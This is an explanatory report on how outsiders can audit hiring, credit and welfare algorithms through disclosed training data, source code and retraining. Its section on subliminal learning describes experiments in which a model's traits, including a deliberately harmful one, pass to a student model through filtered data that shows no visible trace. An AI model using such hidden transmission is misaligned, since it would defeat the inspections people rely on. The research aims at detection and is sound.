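The law also leaves out most scoring systems, since neither a logistic regression for loans nor Rotterdam's decision trees are generative AI. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the California Labor Federation backed the bill partly out of concern that employers might use biased AI systems in hiring and in evaluating staff. After opponents objected, legislators narrowed the bill to generative AI and weakened "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". A résumé screener built on a language model may still fall under the law. It applies to systems for public use, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies one, for example by retraining it, as Popular AI (2026) explains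 in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The largest developers have complied, but with little detail. OpenAI's short document names broad sources, such as public data and data from partners and users. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative services, from Search to YouTube. Anthropic went furthest and tried to address every topic. The *Limits* paper concludes that none of the three gives enough information to prompt changes in how companies train their models. The law's wording allows a good deal of vagueness. An article published by the law firm ECJ notes that a developer might meet the requirement to name its sources with a bare list, which would reveal little if the data came through a broker.

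Elon Musk's company xAI has published a summary but is suing to overturn the law, arguing that the state is forcing it to speak and to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, criticising the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Popular AI reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty still applies. California argues, in part, that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. This is plausible for very broad facts, such as a model having learned mostly from websites in one language, but a summary would not reveal the employer's hiring record.

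AB 2013 also sets no penalty. The state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Developers have a reason to stay vague, because people suing them over copyright or privacy could use a frank summary as evidence. The *Limits* paper compares AI disclosure to food labels, which inspired many of the proposals for it. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped checking labels by random sampling.

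### The two European duties

The EU's AI Act has one data duty for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and another for systems in high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help parties with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Like California's, the summary describes the data but does not let anyone sample it.

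Enforcement is stronger in the EU than in California. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

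Article 10 comes much closer to what an examiner of a hiring or credit model would want. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. Training data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. A passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya applies the same standard to labels. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data, according to SpringLex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*.

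Article 10 does not yet apply to these systems because in July 2026 the EU postponed its start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick, systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a résumé-screening model today and use it for years without Article 10 applying to its training data.

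Once the duty takes effect, the developer will examine its own data. Article 74 of the Act gives supervisory authorities full access to the training data of high-risk systems where they need it for their work, so an authority could reach level 2c. The Act does not give rejected applicants this access.

Even accurate disclosure might change little. After US law required food makers to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it, since over-reporting is less risky for a company than leaving something out. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of sources without saying which ones matter. Loan applicants also do not choose the lender's scoring model, so they may be unable to act on a disclosure as customers are supposed to, by taking their business elsewhere.

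### Data that nobody disclosed

Everything so far assumes that the examiner has the model's actual training data. It is much easier to test whether the developer used the data it disclosed than whether it also used other data. The *Limits* paper borrows the statistical terms precision, meaning that the disclosed data was used to train the model, and recall, meaning that all the data used was disclosed.

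To test precision, the examiner can compare the model's loss on the disclosed records with its loss on similar records that it cannot have seen. Models tend to fit the records they trained on more closely, so if the loss is clearly lower on the disclosed records, the developer probably used them. The two sets have to be alike in other respects, since a model may also do worse on newer records because the economy has changed.

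The same test works for recall only if the examiner already has a copy of the undisclosed data. Someone who suspects that a lender bought a particular broker's file can obtain that file and test it. But a negative result applies only to that file, and there is no general test for every other dataset the lender might have used.

Leaving records out of the disclosed training data can seriously mislead an examiner. Suppose a lender discloses a file that contains 1,000 borrowers from one district, of whom 90 percent repaid, the same as everywhere else. If the lender also trained its model on 3,000 older records from the district, with a repayment rate of 70 percent, the district's combined rate in the training data was 75 percent. An examiner who saw only the disclosed file would find no reason for the model to treat the district differently.

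With language models, it can be hard to say what counts as being in the training data. An inspector who searches for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. A language model can also reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it, by combining fragments, so a match is weak evidence that the passage was in the training data. Dataset owners can make later use easier to detect by planting unique invented records, known as canaries. If a model recognises a canary, its developer almost certainly used the dataset. Canaries don't help an examiner who is looking for a source that nobody marked.

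A vendor can also leave out most of the training data without lying. Many products are made by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means continuing its training on the vendor's own examples. The vendor can publish all of those examples and still know little about the much larger body of text used to train the original model. To close this gap completely, an examiner needs proof of what went into training, which requires the starting conditions or cryptographic records as well as the data.

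### Traits with no visible trace

Even a complete training file can pass on a trait that inspection may miss if another model generated the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

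The researchers got similar results with other animals and with a source model they had trained to behave harmfully. The effect mostly vanished when the model that generated the numbers (the teacher) and the model that learned from them (the student) had different starting weights.

They also tested a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They trained the student only on images of random noise, to copy some of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits. The student could then identify more than half of real digits correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing, but only if it had started with the same weights as the teacher.

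A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why the start matters. Suppose the teacher and student share the starting weights θ, and training has moved the teacher a small distance, to θ + Δ. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs on the training inputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this move points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two together:

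Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at least not against it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to Δ. It also applies only to small steps and cannot be used to predict how much of a trait the student will pick up.

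Later work has reproduced the effect and questioned how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights are public, and that Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in Google's Gemma 3. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation against the OpenAI results. The digit experiment did not use LoRA, so the effect can occur without it, but it may be weaker or rarer in large language models than the owl result suggests.

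The finding matters most when a vendor uses examples generated by one copy of a language model to fine-tune another copy to screen résumés. If the first copy marked down applicants with foreign names, an examiner might find no sign of this in the examples, and filtering out suspicious examples might not remove the bias. This is an extrapolation, since Cloud and colleagues did not test for bias in hiring or lending. Their result is no reason to distrust ordinary loan records, which no model generated, or to expect hidden traits in decision trees, which have no starting weights to share.

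An examiner who finds synthetic data in a file should ask which model generated it and whether that model and the trained model started from the same weights. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but does not expressly require them to name the model that generated it. Without that information, the examiner has to query the trained model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors can definitively attribute what they learn from such queries to the system itself, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive.

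## Reading the source code

Cen and Alur acknowledge that querying a trained model cannot establish what its developers intended. Source code can help establish intent, because programmers choose what to write in it. How much the code can establish about the system's decisions depends on whether a programmer wrote the decision rule.

Suppose a lender uses this hand-written rule:

```
decide(applicant):
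    points = 0
    if income >= 20000:     points = points + 40
    if years_in_job >= 2:   points = points + 30
    if district == "A":     points = points - 25
    if points >= 50: approve, otherwise refuse
```

An applicant with an income of €25,000 and three years in her job gets 70 points, and the lender approves her. If she lives in district A, she gets 45 and the lender refuses her. A reader can work this out without any data. The rule doesn't use sex, so two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. A reader can therefore tell whether a hand-written rule uses a trait, provided they have all of the code and no input is a score calculated elsewhere.

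Another lender uses a program that learns:

```
train(past_loans):
    remove the column "sex"
    weights = small random numbers
    repeat until the loss stops falling:
        shift the weights to lower the loss on past_loans
    save the weights

decide(applicant):
    remove "sex" from the applicant's file
    score = model(weights, file)
    if score >= 0.8: approve, otherwise refuse
```

The district does not appear in this program, but if it is a column in the loan records, it may still determine who gets a loan. The code shows how the lender computed the weights and that the cut-off is 0.8, but not who scores above it.

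### What a reader can still learn

The code of a learning system still contains many of the developer's own choices.

| What to look for | Example | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The columns that the program loads or removes | Whether the remaining columns act as proxies |
| Objective | "Predict who repays within 24 months" | Which groups lose out when the model pursues it |
| Thresholds | A cut-off of 0.8 | How many people in each group fall below it |
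| Fairness constraints | A penalty for unequal approval rates | Whether the developer switched it on, and whether it worked |
| Exceptions | A bonus for existing customers | How many people in each group benefit |

A fairness constraint is usually an extra term in the loss. For two groups a and b, the program might minimise

loss + λ × (approval rate of a − approval rate of b)²

With a large λ, training favours weights that approve both groups at similar rates, even if they predict repayment less well. With λ = 0, the term has no effect. Developers often keep settings like λ in a separate file, so a reader who has only the code may find the constraint without learning whether it was active. Code can also go unused and affect no one, as with Rotterdam's script for testing its fraud model. In 2020, outside auditors read the code of pymetrics, a company that sells hiring assessments, partly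 to check a safeguard of this kind.

Code is most useful as evidence of intent when it contains exceptions. A tester who submits a few thousand ordinary applications could easily miss a line that deducts points from people with one of ten surnames, while someone reading the code could find it in minutes. Code can also help explain a gap that a tester has already found. Kroll and colleagues note that a program may treat two similar people differently because someone wrote a special case for one of them, because the two fall into different categories, or because the rule is very sensitive to small changes. Only the special case is direct evidence that someone meant to treat them differently.

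### When the objective is known but its effects are not

Even people who can read a system's objective may not foresee its effects. In 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when it ranked posts. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of The Washington Post reported this in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021), based on internal documents.

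Facebook gave reactions more weight than likes because it wanted to promote posts that people cared about, and a reaction takes slightly more effort. One employee warned early on that the change might encourage spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook reduced the weight of angry reactions in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

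Facebook's engineers could read the number 5 from the start, but the company had to measure its effect, which depended on how users and publishers behaved. Similarly, if the code trains a hiring model to predict who will stay for two years, a reader may suspect that the model will disadvantage women, because some women left the firm after having children. To find out, the reader needs the personnel records or the trained model.

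### Static analysis and dynamic testing

Static analysis is the study of code without running it. Analysts can read the code themselves or use software that searches it for known kinds of mistakes. In dynamic testing, the analyst runs the program and examines what it does.

Static analysis can miss a great deal. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in open-source software that much of the internet relied on. It came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, but it went unnoticed for two years. The best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it too. Flaws that are hidden deliberately can be harder to spot. Programmers hold contests to write innocent-looking code that secretly miscounts votes or skims money from payments.

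The code may also be only part of what determines the result. Most programs call on other software, and the same line of code can behave differently when the version of that software changes. A program can also use the time of day or random numbers from the operating system, as the visa lottery appears to.

Dynamic testing avoids these problems because the analyst observes actual results, but it shows results only for the inputs tried. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 2³¹⁵ possible files, or about 7 followed by 94 zeros. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of them, and the result for one file does not guarantee the same result for a slightly different one.

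An analyst can do better by using the code to choose which cases to test. The hand-written lending rule has three yes-or-no questions, so it divides all possible applicants into 2³ = 8 classes and treats everyone in a class alike. One test per class covers everyone. This works poorly for Rotterdam's model, because a single tree with nine questions on every path can sort people into 512 classes, and the model adds up the results of 500 trees.

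### A limit on every checking tool

Better software cannot remove all of these limits. Suppose someone sells a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether that program ever treats two people differently because of sex. A mischievous programmer could then write this:

```
contrary(applicant):
    answer = checker(the code of this program)
    if answer is "never uses sex":
        approve men and refuse women
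    otherwise:
        approve everyone
```

The checker is wrong about this program whichever result it gives. If it reports that the program never uses sex, the program refuses women, and if it reports that the program does use sex, the program approves everyone. So no checker can be right about every program.

Alan Turing used a similar argument in the 1930s to show that no program can always determine whether another program will finish running. In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved more generally that, for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such problems noncomputable.

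Kroll and colleagues describe this as the fundamental limit of testing. That is right for programs in general, but Rice's theorem does not stop anyone from proving something about a particular program, such as the hand-written lending rule. For a typical hiring or credit model, the main obstacle is that there are far too many possible applicants to test. Rice's theorem does not rule out testing them all in principle, because such a model takes a fixed list of inputs, each stored with a limited number of digits, and always finishes after a known number of steps.

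### Programs written to be proved correct

Developers can make checking much easier by planning for it. In formal verification, a developer writes a specification, a list of statements that must be true of the program whatever its input, and supplies a proof that a computer can check. Kroll and colleagues report that engineers have used these techniques to ensure that guidance software for aircraft and rockets never crashes. Some programming languages make an error like Heartbleed impossible. The alternative is to trust the developer's confidence. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a radiation therapy machine that was approved based on its manufacturer's claims. A software bug caused it to give unsafe doses in six accidents, and three people died.

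Proofs can also apply to learned models. A reader can prove without seeing the weights that the learning program above passes the counterfactual test, because it removes sex from the applicant's file before it calls the model. But the reader can learn little from that proof about disparate impact, as the hiring model trained without data on sex showed.

An impact ratio is harder to prove because it depends on the applicants as well as the program. Suppose every applicant to the lender with the hand-written rule has the required income and time in work. The rule then approves everyone outside district A and nobody inside it. If 10 percent of both Black and white applicants live in the district, the impact ratio is 1. If the share of Black applicants living there is 40 percent instead, the ratio under the same code is 60/90, or 0.67.

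A proof about the ratio therefore has to include a description of the population. In *FairSquare* (2017), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues built a tool that takes a small decision program and a statistical model of the people it will be used on, and tries to prove whether the ratio stays above a chosen limit. The result is reliable for the real population only to the extent that the statistical model describes it accurately.

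Size is another obstacle. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified safety properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units, and the paper showed that the time such proofs take can grow exponentially with network size. Later tools handle larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether tiny changes to one image can change its label. A large language model that screens résumés has billions of weights, and even specifying what to prove is hard. A résumé can reveal an applicant's sex through a first name, a women's college or a period of maternity leave, so "the same résumé from a man" has no exact definition.

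### What Twitter published

Twitter's recommendation system is a useful test of what outsiders can learn because its owners have published more of its code than most companies do. It does not decide on jobs or loans, however. In the first large release, on 31 March 2023, Twitter withheld the training data and model weights, citing users' safety and privacy.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the code Twitter released in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. The models had learned how to rank tweets from users' past behaviour, so outsiders could not use the code to work out why Twitter had recommended a particular tweet or what kind of content it tended to amplify. They could train their own models, but only on simulated data. For most of the models that detect rule-breaking tweets, Twitter did not release even the training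 code.

Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was the formula that combines predictions of what a user will do. Twitter published it separately because its numbers change too often to keep in the code. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a like counted for half as much as a retweet, and a reply for as much as 27 retweets.

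The code did reveal an exception for paying subscribers. Twitter multiplied their tweets' scores by two to four. Narayanan warns that this does not mean two to four times as many readers, because reach also depends on how users respond, and only Twitter could measure that. People who read the code also found labels for whether a tweet's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics, and deleted them. Outsiders could check how the published code used the labels, but not how the code on Twitter's servers used them.

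### The 2026 releases

Twitter, now called X, published the code for a new system on 20 January 2026. Musk had promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new system relies on a neural network called Phoenix, which predicts how likely a user is to like, share or report each post. X (2026) says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. More of the ranking now depends on learned weights, so readers can learn less from the code. In May the company added a miniature trained model with two layers, which outsiders could use to watch the system run but not to learn how the full-size model ranks posts.

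A much larger release on 13 August included the numbers in the scoring formula. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for reporting a post. Some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X explained the next day that the formula multiplies each number by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The effect of each number therefore depends on the model's predictions. Suppose a viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.001 percent chance of reporting it. The like then adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the score, and the report subtracts 0.00001 × 234 = 0.0023.

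*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists Phoenix's live weights among the parts that X left out. This fits Antipov's report that X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down settings for experiments. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said that people could run the ranker outside the company, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But if the guide is right, no one could tell from the release whether X shows women's posts to fewer people.

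The published numbers also go out of date. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, found that the penalty for a predicted click on "not interested" had risen in four steps from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in early December. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* puts the value of a like at 0.708 by then, so the penalty had fallen relative to a like, from about 86 likes to 79. Mick also could not confirm that a new rule against posts that fish for replies was active, because one switch was not in the public code. In July, Musk had promised to invite third parties to check that the running system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

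### The French benefits score

A much smaller release in France let outsiders learn more about individual decisions. The country's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores households each month to choose which to investigate for overpayments. In November 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the source code of two old versions of the scoring program, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, in *Notation des allocataires*.

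The score came from a logistic regression with about 40 inputs. The agency had derived the weights from past investigations and written them into the program as coefficients, so anyone with the code also had the trained model and could calculate how a household's characteristics changed its score. In an invented example, the constant is −3, the weight for receiving minimum income support is 0.9, and the weight for spending a large share of income on rent is 0.6. A household with neither characteristic scores 1/(1 + e³), or 0.05. A household with both scores 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 0.18, nearly four times as much.

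La Quadrature du Net used the real coefficients to calculate scores for typical households. Low income, unemployment, minimum income support and living in a disadvantaged area all raised the score, so poor households with unstable incomes scored far higher than well-off couples with steady jobs. One of the largest increases was for people who worked while receiving the allowance for disabled adults. Only disabled people receive that allowance, so the code alone is enough to show that the score used disability.

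| Release | Numbers in the scoring formula | Trained model | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, March 2023 | Published separately | Withheld | Withheld |
| X, August 2026 | Published | Withheld, according to *What's missing* | Synthetic data only |
| CNAF, versions from 2010 to 2018 | Published | Published, as coefficients in the code | Not published |

Scores for typical households cannot show how many real households resemble them. Most single parents in France are women, for example, but calculating an impact ratio for women would require the scores of actual claimants, or at least a realistic sample of the population. The coefficients also cannot show whether the differences in scores are justified. A defender of the score can argue that people with unstable incomes receive more overpayments because the agency has to recalculate their benefits more often. La Quadrature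 du Net objects that the agency is then treating people as suspects because the benefit rules are complicated. To judge whether the score is an appropriate and necessary way to find overpayments, a court would need evidence about its accuracy and about less harmful alternatives.

The agency refused to release the version in use in 2023, arguing that fraudsters could exploit it. Claimants could therefore calculate how an old version would have scored them, but they could not determine why the agency was investigating them now.

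## Retraining the model from its disclosed starting conditions

An outsider who retrains a model from its disclosed data, code and starting conditions can test the result, even if the developer has withheld the original weights. If those weights are public, retraining can also show whether the disclosed material produced them.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Install the developer's training code, with the same version of every software library it uses.
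2. Load the same training data in the same order.
3. Set the same initial weights, random seed and other settings, such as the learning rate.
4. Use the same type and number of processors, at the same numerical precision.
5. Train the model and compare it with the developer's.

The strictest comparison is between the weights, but two neural networks can have different weights and still behave identically. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output the same. If the weights don't match, an outsider should therefore also run both models on the same applicants and count the decisions that differ.

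Retraining a simple model is easy. A laptop can fit a logistic regression to 20,000 loan applications in seconds, and the copy's weights should match the original's to several decimal places. The usual obstacle is that the lender won't release the applications. With neural networks, the copy can differ from the original even if the outsider follows every step.

### Why identical runs diverge

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 down to 100. It adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

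Training a neural network involves many long sums, most of them done on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the parts can vary, which can change the result. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that GPUs of different designs can also give different results for the same calculation. According to *OPEN-1B*, an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed.

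The first discrepancies are tiny, but they can grow because every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a very different final model.

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues trained image classifiers 16 times each with the same data, code, hardware and seed, and measured how much the gaps between groups varied. In the most extreme case, a model that classified photographs of faces, the gap between men and women in the rate of positive results ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points. Another model scored 17.9 percent on a measure of disparate impact in one run and 20.4 percent in another, on either side of the 20 percent limit they used. For other models, the gap varied by less than 0.1 points,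 so an examiner has to measure the variation for each model.

### How closely runs can match

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on one machine, and reproducible if it also gives that result on other kinds of machine. Most machine-learning software offers a deterministic mode, but the guarantee is narrow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that PyTorch, a widely used toolkit, guarantees determinism only within one release on one platform, and stops with an error if it has no deterministic version of an operation. The same paper reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, so determinism is possible even for very large models. An outsider retraining such a model would still need the same hardware to rely on getting the same result.

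Gensyn, the company behind OPEN-1B, made the model's training reproducible across NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. Its software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and it arranges the training text in an order that does not depend on how many machines are used. Anyone can replay a single training step on their own computer and should get the published result, identical to the last bit.

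This made training about five times as expensive as with optimised PyTorch. The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, and Gensyn could train OPEN-1B on only about a tenth as much text as the comparable model OLMo 2 1B, which partly explains why OPEN-1B does worse on standard tests. Gensyn also describes the software library that fixes the arithmetic as proprietary, so an auditor has to rely on a tool made by the developer under audit.

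Rounding also matters when two people run the same finished model. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the weights, records and cut-offs fixed and changed only the arithmetic. In strict 32-bit arithmetic, all 204,204 decisions by a language model with 4 billion weights matched those of a more precise 64-bit version. A faster, coarser setting changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA GPU and 39 on another. Only about 22 of these were the same on both, so the chip affected which people got a different result. None of the tests for group gaps that Zhang and Chu had specified in advance changed between pass and fail.

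Compression had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a model with 24 billion weights in an 8-bit format, it selected 54 percent of people instead of 45 percent. Its gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which met a 5-point limit that the uncompressed model had failed. When they made both versions select the same number of people, the compressed model failed too, so they do not conclude that compression made it fairer. An outsider who compares a retrained copy with the original should run both at the same precision, or some of the differences will come from compression rather than training.

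### One recipe, many models

Model multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models, arises because no model is perfect. If one model is wrong about 10 percent of applicants, another can be just as accurate but wrong about different people. Changing the seed is one of the easiest ways to get such a model.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effects of two things that a seed controls, the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained small neural networks to predict from census records whether someone had a high income, with 50 runs for each setting. Overall accuracy was fairly stable, but the difference in error rates between men and women varied widely. When they fixed the data order and changed the initial weights, this gap rose and fell during training in nearly the same way across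 runs (an average correlation of 0.94). When they fixed the initial weights and changed the data order, the correlation was 0.04. In this experiment, a developer who disclosed the initial weights but not the data order would therefore have omitted the main source of variation in the gap.

The effect was strongest for people who were rare in the data. Even after overall accuracy had settled, each further pass through the records changed some predictions. High-income women were the smallest group, and their predictions were almost twice as likely as any other group's to change at least once.

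The seed can also matter more than a deliberate design choice. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model using 460 hours of recordings, varying the seed and how strongly the model compressed the audio. The seed accounted for 85.3 percent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3 percent. Ordinary testing on speech similar to the training recordings would not have revealed the problem, because error rates there differed by only 0.04 percentage points across six seeds. On a more varied collection they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that had done best on the familiar speech did worst. All the runs began from the same weights, so the seed acted mainly through the order of the data and the random switching-off of parts of the network during training.

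However, compression affected the gaps by age and gender more than the seed did. The effect of the seed also shrank when the researchers used 960 hours of more varied speech. Six seeds are too few for a precise estimate, and none of these experiments involved a real hiring or credit model.

Studies of individual decisions rarely isolate the seed. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a simple measure for individuals, the conflict ratio. For a set of models with similar accuracy, it is the number of models in the minority divided by the total:

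conflict ratio = min(models that approve, models that refuse) / all models

If 60 of 100 models would approve an applicant and 40 would refuse her, her conflict ratio is 0.4. At the maximum of 0.5, the models are evenly split, and her result depends entirely on which one the lender happened to keep. In one experiment, researchers trained 253 decision trees on the same 7,000 census records, changing the seed and settings such as the depth of the trees. When they also varied the training records, the models disagreed about more people, so experiments that change only the seed probably understate how arbitrary a decision is.

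*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) estimates that in one experiment on COMPAS, the criminal risk score, about 20 percent of the predictions were essentially coin flips between equally plausible models. This figure does not isolate the effect of the seed either.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the AI Act's requirement to document accuracy for "specific persons" supports giving lenders and employers such figures. The requirement can also be read more narrowly, since it mentions groups of people too. A developer can reduce the arbitrariness by combining the outputs of many models, as *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes, but this doesn't remove prejudice that the models learned from their labels.

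### Choosing the most favourable seed

Because of multiplicity, data and code narrow down which model a developer trained, but they do not identify it unless the developer also discloses the starting conditions. Suppose a lender publishes everything except the seed and data order, and an outsider trains 50 models. If their impact ratios all lie between 0.92 and 0.95, the outsider has good reason to expect the lender's model to be in that range too. If the ratios run from 0.74 to 0.84, the outsider cannot tell whether the lender's model falls below the four-fifths threshold.

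The lender can exploit this spread by trying many seeds and publishing a favorable one. Suppose the impact ratio varies across seeds along a bell curve with a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A single run then has about a 9 percent chance of reaching 0.8. If the lender tries 20 seeds, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 percent. Anyone who retrains the model from the published seed will confirm the result.

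Trying many seeds can be an honest and easy way to look for a less discriminatory alternative. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) recommends deliberately looking for fairer models among equally accurate ones. If the lender uses the model it found, applicants may benefit. But part of the good result may be luck in the test sample, so the lender should check the model on applicants whose data wasn't used to choose it. The result is also weak evidence about the lender's method. If the lender retrains every year with a new seed, as Rotterdam retrained its welfare model, next year's impact ratio will probably be closer to 0.76.

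A favourable run can reverse a conclusion. Qian and colleagues tested a technique meant to stop a model from exaggerating the biases in its data. In one pair of runs it appeared to work, with a bias score of 6.1 percent with the technique and 7.8 percent without it. Over 16 runs, however, the average was 8.7 percent with the technique and 7.4 percent without it. A developer that claims its method reduces bias should therefore report every run.

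### Training transcripts

Retraining a large model in full takes too much computing power to be a routine check. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out that a government that did this would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. They propose a less computationally demanding check called Proof-of-Training-Data, adapted from an earlier scheme for establishing who had trained a model.

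The developer gives a verifier a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier can check the transcript in several ways.

As one check, the protocol requires the developer to compute the seed from the hashes of all the training examples. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file of any size, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file. The seed determines both the initial weights and the data order, so a developer who later names a different dataset would get a different order, inconsistent with the checkpoints.

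The verifier also checks whether the checkpoints fit the data the developer claims to have used. Models fit recently seen examples unusually well, which Choi and colleagues measure as follows:

memorisation = average loss on examples held back from training − loss on the example

This number should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, 1 percent of the examples was enough to show this pattern.

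If part of the transcript looks suspicious, the verifier can retrain that segment. Call the checkpoints at its start and end W₀ and W₁, and the verifier's own result V. The verifier calculates

error = ‖V − W₁‖ / [½(‖V − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)]

which compares the mismatch with the distance the weights moved during the segment. Some mismatch is acceptable because of rounding, so the verifier has to set a tolerance.

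Choi and colleagues estimate that the seed and memorisation checks need as little as 1.3 percent of the computation used in training. Retraining segments requires additional computation, and the amount depends on how many segments the verifier chooses.

In one test of the protocol, researchers secretly added data to a single training segment, either 50 percent more text from the same source or 5 percent more from a collection of computer code. The memorisation check did not detect either addition, because it covers only the disclosed examples. But the weights had changed unusually far during the segment, and retraining revealed the difference. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still go undetected, as would small direct changes to the weights. The protocol also cannot handle reinforcement learning, which developers now use for many language models, because the training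 data is not known in advance. And the verifier has to see the developer's confidential data and weights, which zero-knowledge proofs of training are meant to avoid.

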